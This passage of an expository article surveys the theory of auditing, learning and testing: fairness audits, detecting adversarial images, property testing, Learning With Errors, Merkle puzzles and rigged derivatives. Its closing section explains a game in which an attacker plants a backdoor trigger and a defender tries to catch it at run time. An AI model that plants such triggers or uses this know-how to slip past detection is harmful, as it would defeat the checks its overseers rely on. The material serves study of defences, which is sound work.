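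*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) has since extended the hardness result to homogeneous halfspaces. The proof relies on the hardness of the same problem, Learning With Errors. In this problem, someone picks a secret direction s and, for many random points x, publishes the position of x along s, with a little noise added and the result wrapped around a short interval as hours wrap around a clock. The task is to tell these numbers from purely random ones.

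Huang and Juba turn each number into a decision, "accept" if it falls in the first half of the interval and "reject" otherwise. If the numbers are random, so are the decisions, and no group is favoured. If they come from a secret direction, the accepted points lie in thin stripes across it. The population thins out away from the centre, so on one side each accepting stripe contains slightly more people than the rejecting stripe just beyond it, and that half of the population gets slightly more than its share of acceptances. An auditor who could detect this excess would solve Learning With Errors.

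The new theorem is consistent with the 2024 algorithm, which works for any fixed tolerance. The theorem concerns tolerances that shrink as the number of attributes d grows, at a rate of 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) for any c > 0. It is also asymptotic, so it doesn't show that an audit with 20 attributes is infeasible.

### A learner and an auditor with the same tool

Kearns and colleagues also used the equivalence to train fairer classifiers. They set up a game between a Learner, who picks a classifier, and an Auditor, who picks a group. The Learner tries to minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty for unfairness, and the Auditor puts the penalty on the group with the largest violation. In each round, both players can compute their best move with a single call to a *cost-sensitive classification oracle*, though they call it on different classes of rules. This oracle finds the rule with the lowest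 total loss when the loss for each label can vary by example, and it is equivalent to an agnostic learner.

One version of the game provably reaches a near-optimal fair classifier in a polynomial number of steps if its oracles are perfect. The experiments used a simpler version, which provably converges only in the limit, and replaced the oracles with linear regression. The data described 1,994 US communities. The Learner used 122 features to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, while the Auditor searched for unfairly treated groups among those defined by halfspaces over 18 attributes, mostly about race.

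Always predicting "low crime" would have been wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The game produced classifiers ranging from 12 per cent error with a violation of 0.025 to 21 per cent error with no measured violation. The Auditor used linear regression to look for unfair groups, so a stronger search might have found one where it found none.

### Detecting a doctored picture and labelling it correctly

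Tramèr proved that a detector robust to distance ε yields a classifier robust to ε/2. To prove this, let x be a clean picture with true label y. The detector fails on x if it refuses or mislabels x, or if it accepts some picture within distance ε of x and gives it a label other than y. The classifier fails on x if it gives any picture within ε/2 of x a label other than y.

Recall that the constructed classifier copies the detector's label for a picture z or, if the detector refuses z, its label for some accepted picture z′ within ε/2 of z. If there is no such picture, it guesses. Now suppose this classifier mislabels some z within ε/2 of x. There are three ways this can have happened:

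- The detector accepted z with a wrong label. Since z is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
- The detector refused z and gave the nearby z′ a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the detector fails on x here too.
- The detector refused everything within ε/2 of z. That includes x, and refusing a clean picture counts as a failure.

The classifier therefore fails only on pictures where the detector also fails, so its failure rate is no higher than the detector's. Tramèr compares the argument to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

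In the other direction, a classifier robust to distance ε/2 gives a detector robust to distance ε. The detector refuses a picture z if the classifier gives any picture within ε/2 of z a different label. Suppose the detector accepts an altered picture z, at most ε from the original x, with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z, including the midpoint between x and z. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at x. (This step needs a distance for which midpoints exist, as they do for the usual measures of change to an image.) The detector may refuse more clean pictures than the classifier would mislabel, so this conversion can reduce accuracy on them.

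Both constructions add computation only when a picture arrives, so the equivalence holds for data but not for computing time. The added computation can be enormous. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9^3072 nearby pictures, or about 10^2931.

### A check on fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims in detector papers, even though the classifier it constructs is too slow to run. If a paper reports a detector with some robust accuracy at distance ε, the theorem implies that a classifier with the same accuracy at ε/2 exists, and Tramèr compared that accuracy with the best known classifiers. Many papers report only error rates, so Tramèr estimated the robust error by adding the share of clean pictures refused, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate. This sum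 may count some errors twice, in which case the detector's claimed robust accuracy is even higher.

Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Some of the comparisons, with distances as Euclidean (ℓ2) or as the largest change to any one colour value (ℓ∞):

| Images | Detector's distance ε | Accuracy implied by the paper | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
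|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.2 (ℓ2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.0 (ℓ2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

The last two rows show the two detectors whose claims were plausible. One of the others was said to withstand changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap in that other picture.

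A failed check does not prove that a detector is weak, because unlimited computing at inference might make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, since existing classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already achieves perfect robust accuracy on the training images but much lower robust accuracy on new ones. Stronger attacks also later broke several of the detectors. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to them.

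Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proved, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had 39 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255.

### What researchers have shown since 2025

Papers still report large gains from detection. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a detector raises one classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88 to 83.08 per cent under an attack that adapts to the defence. To apply Tramèr's check, one would compare the higher figure with the best classifiers at half the attack distance, after deducting the clean pictures that the detector refuses. The detector flagged 73 per cent of attacked pictures overall, but the reported figures imply that it caught only about 62 per cent of those that fooled the classifier.

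Tramèr left open whether an efficient reduction exists. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a fast one from robustness to detection in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They use the classifier's *margin*, its confidence in the top label minus its confidence in the runner-up. An attack that changes the label must cross a point where the margin is zero, and an alteration of size at most ε cannot move the picture far past that point. If the network's outputs change by at most L per unit of distance, the altered picture's margin is at most a fixed multiple of Lε. A detector that refuses every picture with a margin at or below that value therefore catches every successful attack within ε, without searching nearby pictures.

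The detector also rejects clean pictures with small margins. Nobody knows a useful value of L for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each picture. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack they tested, and between 62 and 82 per cent of those rejections came with a proof. At a distance of 0.5, however, one detector rejected 93.6 per cent of clean pictures. Training the classifier to resist attacks reduced that to 32.2 per cent. This fits Tramèr's theorem, since good detection still depended on a robust classifier. The result does not provide a fast method for the opposite direction, from a detector to a classifier.

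Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that for classification, defending by detecting attacks is equivalent to defending by answering them correctly when both attacker and defender have limited resources. The equivalence can fail for generative tasks, where one question can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a case in which a defender can answer attacks correctly but provably cannot detect them.

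*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of the work, gives an example of how this can happen. Each question is a position, often encrypted, in a long step-by-step calculation, and a valid answer is any position sufficiently further on. An attacker can feed a model its own answers until it fails, then ask a freshly encrypted question from that depth. The model can't flag the question, because encryption hides its depth. But a defender who does new computation after receiving the question can continue the calculation from there, without decrypting it, and answer correctly.

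In classification, by contrast, two correct answers must agree, so if two models disagree, at least one is wrong. Gluch and colleagues use this to prove that every learnable classification task has either one attack that fools all defenders or one defence that withstands all attackers, as long as the opponents are limited to roughly the square root of the computing that the attack or defence uses. Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in their setting, because the attacker may submit any input and the defender only has to flag attacks at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

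### Where the attacker comes in

Kearns and colleagues prove that an auditor's search for an unfair group is equivalent to a learner's search for a predictive rule, in both data and computing time, up to small losses. Tramèr proves that two of the defender's tools are equivalent, but only in the amount of data needed. Neither theorem is directly about an attacker's search for an exploit.

In the fairness audit, an outsider who wants to expose the bank and has the same data as the auditor faces exactly the same problem. This needs no theorem, since both are looking for the same group. But a bank that sets out to discriminate can choose the group first and build the classifier around it, so it never has to search.

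The attacker starts from a clean picture and looks for a nearby one that the detector accepts and mislabels. Tramèr's theorem bounds the share of pictures for which such an alteration exists, but not how long it takes to find. In practice, attackers search with approximate methods and need to succeed only once. The classifier in Tramèr's construction searches a similar neighbourhood, but the guarantee fails if it ever misses an accepted picture there.

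## Can an auditor test a system with less data than it takes to learn it?

To find an unfair group, an auditor has to learn something about how the bank decides, but some audits need only a yes-or-no answer about the whole decision rule. Suppose each loan application has 1,000 yes/no fields, and the bank says its rule uses only 20 of them. The auditor could collect enough past decisions to reconstruct the rule, but checking whether any 20-field rule fits might take less data. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron connected these two tasks in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*. *Property testing* is the study of how to tell functions that have some property from functions that are far from having it.

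### What "far" leaves out

The distance between two rules f and g is the probability that they disagree on a random applicant x:

dist(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

A rule is ε-far from a property if its distance from every rule with the property is at least ε. A tester must accept any rule that has the property, and reject any rule that is ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer. If a rule lacks the property but is less than ε away, the tester may give either answer.

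Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the bank secretly uses a 21st field. The tester must reject if even the best 20-field rule gets 5 per cent of the bank's decisions wrong, but may accept if some 20-field rule gets only 0.1 per cent wrong.

This tolerance makes it possible to test with few queries, but it can also cause the tester to miss exploits. Suppose a 300-switch lock opens without a key on about one setting in a billion. Its distance from a lock that never opens is about 10^-9, so a tester with ε = 0.01 may accept it. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) notes that any function of n switches is ε-close to the function that is always 0 if fewer than ε · 2^n inputs make it output 1. The auditor could set ε below one in a billion, but would then need about a billion queries, as with any rare trigger.

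*Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) introduces a stricter distance measure, which divides the number of disagreements by the number of inputs on which f is 1. A lock with any exploits is then at distance 1 from a lock with none. But testers in this model receive random satisfying inputs, which for the lock would be working exploits. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) notes that without these samples, finding even one satisfying input might take a huge number of queries. The model is therefore useful for studying what known exploits have in common, but not for finding the first one.

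### A learner always yields a tester

The amount of data needed to learn a rule depends mainly on how flexible the class of possible rules is. Suppose a door may be open during one stretch of the day, so each rule in the class has the form "open from time a to time b". The class *shatters* the times 9:00 and 15:00, meaning that it contains a rule for each of the four possible patterns of open and closed at those times. It can't shatter any three times, because a single stretch that includes the first and last must also include the middle one. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, so here it is 2. With k stretches it is 2k.

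Learning a rule to within error ε takes on the order of d/ε random samples, up to a factor of log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension. A *proper* learner, one that only outputs rules with the property, also provides a tester. For ε = 0.1, the auditor runs a proper learner to find a rule h with the property. If the bank's rule has the property too, h will probably disagree with it on at most 5 per cent of applicants. The auditor then compares h with the bank's decisions on 200 fresh applicants and rejects the bank's rule if the two disagree on more than 15.

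If the learner has succeeded, the expected number of disagreements is at most 10. If the bank's rule is 0.1-far from the property, the expected number is at least 20, because h has the property and is therefore far from the bank's rule. With a cut-off of 15, the comparison gives the wrong answer less than 15 per cent of the time in either case. An improper learner wouldn't work, because it might output an accurate rule that lacks the property, and the comparison wouldn't detect this.

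The tester uses on the order of 1/ε fresh samples, however complicated the class is. Testing therefore never takes much more data than proper learning, and the open question is when it takes much less.

### Halfspaces give no discount

*VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) studies an auditor who sees random labelled samples from an unknown distribution. It proves that testing whether a rule over n numbers is a halfspace takes at least on the order of n/log n samples, while learning a halfspace takes about n. It finds similarly small gaps for unions of intervals, intersections of halfspaces and decision trees.

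The proof uses a tester to estimate the size of a population. Suppose each applicant is described by 1,000 numbers, and a coin flip determines each decision. If the population contains only 1,001 different applicants, with no special alignment such as three on a line, then some halfspace fits any pattern of decisions, and the tester must accept. If it contains five times as many applicants, random decisions are almost certainly far from every halfspace, and the tester must reject. The tester can therefore distinguish a small population from a large one, which earlier work had shown requires on the order of n/log n samples.

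This left open whether a tester could save the factor of log n. Some properties allow such a saving. Testing whether a function is 1 on at most k inputs takes on the order of k/log k samples, compared with k for learning, because a tester may reject on strong statistical evidence without a witness. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, ruled out such a saving for halfspaces by proving that testing takes on the order of n/ε samples, the same as learning.

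One of the paper's two proofs, found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, hides a key in the data. The key a is a list of n random numbers. Each sample contains n random signs x and a number written in binary. That number is the weighted sum a·x, rounded down, plus a term b that is either +1 or −1. The label is b in one version of the data and an independent coin flip in the other. Someone who knows the key can subtract a·x from the number to recover b. This subtraction is itself a weighted sum, so the labels in the first version follow a halfspace.

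An auditor with far fewer than n samples has fewer equations than unknowns. For almost any key that fits the samples in the first version, a slightly different key fits the same samples in the second, so the auditor can't tell a perfect halfspace from pure noise.

### Properties that two samples can refute

For the bank's 20 fields, testing takes much less data than learning. To show that a particular set of 20 fields is not enough, the auditor needs only two applicants who match on all 20 and got different decisions. There are about a million ways to fill in 20 fields, but by the birthday paradox, there is an even chance that some two of about 1,200 random applicants match. A function that depends on at most k of its variables is a *k-junta*. Blais and colleagues used matching pairs to test for k-juntas with a number of samples that grows roughly as 2^(k/2), whereas learning one takes at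 least on the order of 2^k.

Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, found the exact rate, up to a constant factor:

(1/ε) · (√(2^k · log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k)).

Ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε, this comes to about 10,000 samples for 20 fields out of 1,000, compared with about a million for learning the rule. Finding *which* 20 fields the bank uses (the search problem) takes as many samples as finding whether 20 are enough (the decision problem), although no easy reduction connects the two.

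Testing takes less data than learning, but it doesn't take less computing time. The method that achieves this rate checks every set of 20 fields, about 3 × 10^41 sets in all. Beretta and colleagues note that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of SAT, no tester that works for every distribution can run in time n^(k − c) for any constant c > 0.

Monotone rules also take less data to test than to learn. A rule is monotone if changing a field from 0 to 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Two applicants are again enough to show that a rule isn't monotone, if the rejected one has a 1 in every field where the accepted one does. With 20 fields, the VC dimension is 184,756, but testing takes on the order of 2^10, or about a thousand, samples. Blais and colleagues proved this for any distribution. For n fields, the number of samples is on the order of 2^(n/2), which is still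 far too many when n = 1,000.

These properties differ from halfspaces in the size of their witnesses. Among points with no special alignment, proving that no halfspace fits takes n + 2 labelled points, because every smaller sample has a halfspace that fits it, whatever its labels.

### Choosing the questions

An auditor who can submit made-up inputs may need far fewer of them. Suppose a lock is meant to open exactly when an odd number of the switches in some secret set are on. The lock's function f is then *linear* in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, meaning f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all switch settings x and y. *On Sample-Based Testers* (Goldreich and Ron, 2015) describes the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, in which the auditor picks x and y at random, queries f on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the equation holds.

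Suppose the lock actually opens when switches 1 and 2 are both on. This rule disagrees with every linear function on at least a quarter of all settings. If x has only switch 1 on and y has only switch 2 on, the lock stays shut for both but opens for x + y, so these three settings are a witness. Of the 16 equally likely ways to set the first two switches in x and y, 6 break the equation, so each round detects the fault with probability 3/8. Three rounds take nine queries and detect it about 76 per cent of the time, however many switches the lock has. In general, on the order of 1/ε queries are enough.

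An auditor who can't choose which settings to test loses this advantage. If 290 settings of 300 switches are drawn at random, the chance that any one is a sum of others is below one in a thousand. If none is, some linear function will fit the results, whatever they are. Linearity is the exception among Goldreich and Ron's positive results, because testing it from samples takes no less data than learning.

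Choosing queries helps much less if the owner also specifies that the secret set contains exactly k switches. Blais, Brody and Matulef (2012) proved in *Property Testing Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity* that testing this property, called *k-linearity*, takes at least on the order of k queries when k is at most half of n. The proof uses a known result about communication. If Alice and Bob each have a list of k switches, and their lists share either one switch or none, they must exchange on the order of k bits to find out which.

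Let f be the linear function for Alice's list and g the one for Bob's. A shared switch cancels out in f + g, so f + g uses 2k switches if the lists share none and 2k − 2 if they share one. Any two different linear functions disagree on half of all settings, so Alice and Bob could use a tester for (2k − 2)-linearity to find out which case they are in. They can answer each of its queries by exchanging two bits, f(x) and g(x). If the tester needed far fewer than k queries, they could solve the problem with fewer bits than it requires.

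*An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (Bshouty, 2020) gives a tester that uses on the order of k log k + 1/ε queries, matching the best lower bound. For a lock with 300 switches and k = 150, testing takes about as many queries as learning, since 300 queries, one for each switch, are enough to determine any linear function.

### Knowing where the inputs come from

Knowing the distribution can help as much as choosing the inputs. If the auditor knows the inputs are Gaussian, about √n samples are enough to test for a halfspace, and with queries the number doesn't depend on n. *Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity* (Kearns and Ron, 1998) gives a simple example with the door that may open during k stretches of the day. The auditor divides the day into equal short cells, pairs up observations that fall in the same cell, and checks that nearly all pairs agree. For a fixed ε this takes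 on the order of √k random observations, but the test is only guaranteed to reject schedules that are far from having even k/ε stretches.

But verifying the assumption may take more data than the test itself. Checking that inputs of n bits are uniformly distributed takes a number of samples exponential in n. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a tester abstain when the distribution isn't the one it was designed for. For rules that are a single list of conditions joined by "and", this protection requires almost no extra data. For monotone rules, it raises the number of queries from about √n to at least 2 raised to a power of about n^(1/4).

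How much an auditor saves thus depends on the property and on the access. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and ε:

| Property | Inputs | Samples to learn | Samples to test | Queries to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | unknown distribution | n | n | n |
| Halfspace | Gaussian | n | √n | constant |
| k-junta | unknown distribution | 2^k | 2^(k/2) | k |
| Monotone | unknown distribution | 2^n | 2^(n/2) | exponential in n |
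| Linear | uniform | n | n | constant |
| k-linear | uniform | k | k | k |

Every test in the table needs at least on the order of 1/ε samples or queries, where ε is the tolerated distance. An auditor who can choose queries needs far less data to test for a 20-junta than to learn one when ε is 0.01, but even the constant-query tests take billions of queries when ε is one in a billion.

### Reading the weights

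An auditor with access to a neural network's weights can measure distance differently. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) studied small networks that take n bits and output 0 or 1. If an output of 1 means that a door opens, a network that always outputs 0 has no exploits. Deciding exactly whether a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard. Their tester reads the weights between randomly selected nodes, and the number of weights it reads doesn't depend on the network's size. It also detects some networks that output 1 so rarely that trying random inputs would take exponentially long to produce a single 1.

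The number of weights the tester reads is still large because it grows as 1/ε^6. At ε = 0.1, that is a million times a further factor. A tester that may reject only when it has proof must read at least on the order of m weights, where m is the number of nodes in the network's middle layer. So here a probably correct answer requires reading far fewer weights than a proven one. The number also stops being constant if distance depends on an unknown distribution of inputs.

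In this model, ε is the fraction of weights that would have to change for the network to output 0 on nearly all inputs. At ε = 0.1, the tester may therefore accept a network that has exploits if changing a tenth of its weights would remove nearly all of them.

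## Does equal difficulty survive when the attacker planted the flaw?

If a programmer planted the toy lock's test routine, the auditor has to search for a setting that the programmer already knows. Cryptography depends on the same kind of advantage, because the person who makes a key can read messages that nobody else can. In Learning With Errors, the problem that Huang and Juba used to show that some fairness audits are hard, detecting a hidden key and recovering it are almost equally hard for outsiders, but the person who chose the key already knows it.

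### Detecting a hidden key and recovering it

Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with four secret numbers between 0 and 16. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only remainders after division by 17 count. The solver sees a list of equations such as

14s1 + 15s2 + 5s3 + 2s4 ≈ 8

13s1 + 14s2 + 14s3 + 6s4 ≈ 16

where each right-hand side may be off by 1. The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11), which makes the left-hand sides 7 and 0. (The numbers wrap around, so 16 is next to 0.)

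If the equations had no errors, school algebra would recover the secret from about four of them. But every step that combines equations also combines their errors, and the resulting equations soon become useless. The fastest algorithms that Regev describes take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

The search problem is to find the secret. The decision problem is only to tell whether there is one, or whether the right-hand sides are random numbers. Suppose an auditor has a tester for the decision problem and wants to find s2. The auditor guesses a value k, picks a random number r for each equation, and adds r to the coefficient of s2 and r·k to the right-hand side. If k is 13, both sides have gone up by the same amount, so the equation still holds to within 1. With r = 4, for instance, the first equation becomes

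14s1 + 2s2 + 5s3 + 2s4 ≈ 9

and its left-hand side is now 8. If the guess is wrong, the right-hand side is off by a further r·(k − s2). Because 17 is prime and r is random, this product is equally likely to be any remainder, so the right-hand sides turn into random numbers. The tester therefore reports a secret for the correct guess and random numbers for every other guess.

Each coordinate takes at most 17 guesses, so all four take at most 68, although there are 83,521 possible secrets. With 256 coordinates modulo 65,537, the auditor needs at most about 17 million guesses, compared with some 10^1233 possible secrets. MIT lecture notes describe a reduction by Micciancio and Peikert that needs fewer guesses because it guesses each coordinate bit by bit. For a modulus of 65,536, each coordinate has 16 bits, so a few thousand guesses are enough for all 256.

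Regev's reduction needs a prime modulus that isn't too large and a tester that almost never makes a mistake. The need for a reliable solver was a serious problem for SAT, but here the auditor can avoid it. The auditor picks a random t and adds the matching combination of coefficients to each right-hand side, which changes the secret from s to s + t. Repeating this with new values of t gives many shifted secrets, and a tester that works for only a modest share of secrets will work for some of them. The auditor can recognise when it does, because the tester then behaves differently on the equations than on random numbers. So the two problems are equally hard for typical secrets as well as for the worst ones, up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

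None of this work falls on the person who chose the secret. In Regev's encryption scheme, that person publishes the equations and keeps the secret as a key. To send a 0, someone adds up a random selection of the equations. To send a 1, they do the same and then add 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side. The two equations above add up to

10s1 + 12s2 + 2s3 + 8s4 ≈ 7.

The keyholder computes the left-hand side, 7, and subtracts it from the right-hand side. The result is 0, so the message was 0. If the sender had added 8, the result would have been 8 and the message 1. An outsider would have to solve the equations first.

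### Why encryption needs unequal effort

Encryption is useful only if reading a message takes its recipient less work than it takes an eavesdropper. A scheme from the 1970s, which Merkle described in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, shows how a private choice can create such a gap. Two people can agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap, but an eavesdropper must do work that grows as the square of theirs.

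In *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, Barak and Mahmoody (2008) describe the protocol. Alice sends Bob n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a different secret. Bob picks one at random, solves it, and sends back a hash of the secret. Alice made the puzzles, so she can tell which secret he found, and they use it as their key. Eve, an eavesdropper, sees every puzzle and the hash but doesn't know which puzzle Bob picked, so on average she has to solve about half of them, which takes around n²/2 steps.

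If n is a million and everyone's computer does a million steps per second, Bob needs one second and Eve about six days. The gap widens as computers improve. If computers become a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob can raise n to a billion and still spend one second, but Eve would need about 16 years.

Barak and Mahmoody proved that no scheme can beat this quadratic gap if it uses only a *random oracle*, a public random function whose values can be learned only by looking them up one at a time. If Alice and Bob each make n lookups, Eve can always find their key with on the order of n² lookups. The best attack known before needed about n^6, so a scheme that took a billion lookups to use might have taken 10^54 to break. The theorem lowers that limit to around 10^18. Everyday encryption has a much larger gap, but it relies on particular algebraic problems that might turn out to be easier than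 they look.

A quantum computer could remove Merkle's gap entirely, since it could find the key with about n lookups. Breaking the scheme would then cost as much as using it, and it would protect nothing. (Researchers have since found another scheme that keeps a gap of roughly n to n^(3/2) against quantum attackers.)

When an auditor and an attacker face equally hard searches, the owner can't count on exploits being harder for the attacker to find, and the attacker can't count on the auditor missing them. If the attacker planted the flaw, however, the attacker again has an advantage over the auditor, as Alice, who made the puzzles, has over Eve.

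### Bad assets that buyers can't find

A planted flaw can stay hidden even when the inspector sees everything on offer. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) showed this in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets such as mortgages. They start from the lemons problem. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 and a fifth of all used cars are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800, so owners who know their cars are good may refuse to sell, leaving only the lemons.

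Derivatives can, in theory, protect the buyer from what the seller secretly knows. A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* gives the example of a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells a claim on the first $80 million and keeps the rest. If the bank secretly knows that the default rate is 15 per cent, the whole pool is worth $5 million less than the buyer thinks. But if the defaults are independent, the claim is worth only about $0.15 million less.

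This protection can fail if the bank sells many such products and decides which assets go into which. In the model Arora and colleagues use, assets come in classes, such as loans in one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Assets in good classes default half the time, and assets in lemon classes always do. The bank knows which classes are lemons. Suppose each product pools 10,000 assets from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 5,150 of them default. Without lemons, about 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of 50, so the product fails about 0.1 per cent of the time. If 300 of the assets (3 per cent) are lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,150, and the product fails about half the time.

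Suppose one asset in a thousand is a lemon. If the bank distributes the assets at random, each product gets about ten lemons, and about 0.2 per cent of products fail. If it puts 300 lemons into one of every thirty products, about 1.8 per cent fail. Arora and colleagues call such a rigged set of products a "booby trap". It benefits the bank, which sold the products at full price but pays out on them less often. For products assembled from other products, they found that a trap can destroy almost all of the expected payout.

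The buyer can see which assets each product contains, but not which classes are lemons. The offer can be drawn as a network that links each product to the classes its assets come from. A trap is a group of products and classes with more links than chance would produce. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every group, and would know that any trap was deliberate, because random assignment almost never creates one. With 1,000 classes, of which 100 are lemons, that means checking about 6 × 10^139 sets of classes. For a real buyer, the task is equivalent to the *hidden dense subgraph problem*, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm at the relevant sizes.

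This result has weaker support than the results on SAT. Its assumption is more specialised than P ≠ NP, and Arora and colleagues state it in nearly the strongest form that known algorithms allow, so a better algorithm would reduce the size of the traps that can stay hidden. The result is not evidence that any bank planted such a trap. Arora and colleagues point out that this would be difficult to check against historical data, partly because the market has not been transparent.

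The same difficulty also hurts honest sellers. The overloaded products and classes would be a short proof that a trap exists, but researchers don't expect a simple way to prove that none does. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the tampering even after they have lost money. Buyers who can't check must therefore price every offer as if it contained a trap. In one numerical example, a seller with an average number of lemons loses 2.34 per cent of the value of a lemon-free portfolio when buyers can check for traps, and 8.54 per cent when they can't. Selling the assets without derivatives would cost this seller 6.23 per cent, and selling nothing would cost 9 per cent.

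A different design might make the products safer. The current ones are easy to rig because each payout depends on a simple count of defaults, which a few hundred lemons can shift. Arora and colleagues propose payouts based on other functions of the assets. A seller could shift these payouts only by concentrating many more lemons in each product, and existing algorithms could then find the trap.

### A game with a planted trigger

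The buyer of a derivative has to inspect the whole offer in advance. The owner of a lock or an AI model may also be able to check each input when it arrives, which is run-time detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed how much this helps against a *backdoor*, a planted flaw that makes a system misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger. They set up a game for an attacker and a defender:

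1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh ordinary input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

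The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows, but doesn't have the other function to compare it with.

The attacker may not choose the trigger x*, and must commit to f before seeing it. Christiano and colleagues show why with a very simple class, which we can picture as 300-switch locks that each open at exactly one setting. If the attacker could see x* first, it could let f be the lock that opens at x* and f* be a lock that opens at some other random setting, so that planting the backdoor removes the opening at x*. With or without the backdoor, the defender would then receive a lock that opens at a random setting and an unrelated input that almost certainly doesn't open it. No defender could do better than guess, even though these locks are as easy to learn as any class could be.

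The actual order of moves prevents this. The attacker commits to a lock f before the trigger is drawn at random, so the trigger almost certainly fails to open f. Since f* must behave differently from f on the trigger, f* must open on it. The defender therefore only needs to try the input and reject it if the lock opens. An ordinary input would open the lock with probability 2^-300.

### Rare triggers are easier to catch in use

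Without limits on computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on ε and on d, the VC dimension of the class (the measure of flexibility that also determines how much data learning takes). Christiano and colleagues proved that it is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Their proof gives constants as well. Some defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and for every defence there is an attacker who holds it to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If either number is below 1/2, guessing does better. For a class with d = 20, such as doors that are open during up to ten stretches of the day, the bounds are:

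| Largest share of ordinary inputs that may change (ε) | Best defence wins at least | Best defence wins at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 99.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Rarer triggers took more queries to find in black-box testing, but they are easier to catch here because the defender already has the input in question and the attacker has less freedom to alter the function.

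The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker picks d inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers, gives probability ε to each of d − 1 of them, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker then chooses f's answers on the d − 1 rare inputs at random. If the trigger is one of these inputs, the attacker reverses the answer there. Reversing one answer leaves the pattern just as random, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of the rare inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and in that case the defender loses half the time.

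The defender tries to predict the clean function's output on the suspicious input. To do this, the defender runs the received function on a small random sample of inputs, learns a rule from the results, and applies the rule to the suspicious input. If the function is clean, the prediction should match its actual output. If it has a backdoor, a sample that misses all the altered inputs looks just like a sample from the clean function, so the prediction should match the clean output and differ from the actual one.

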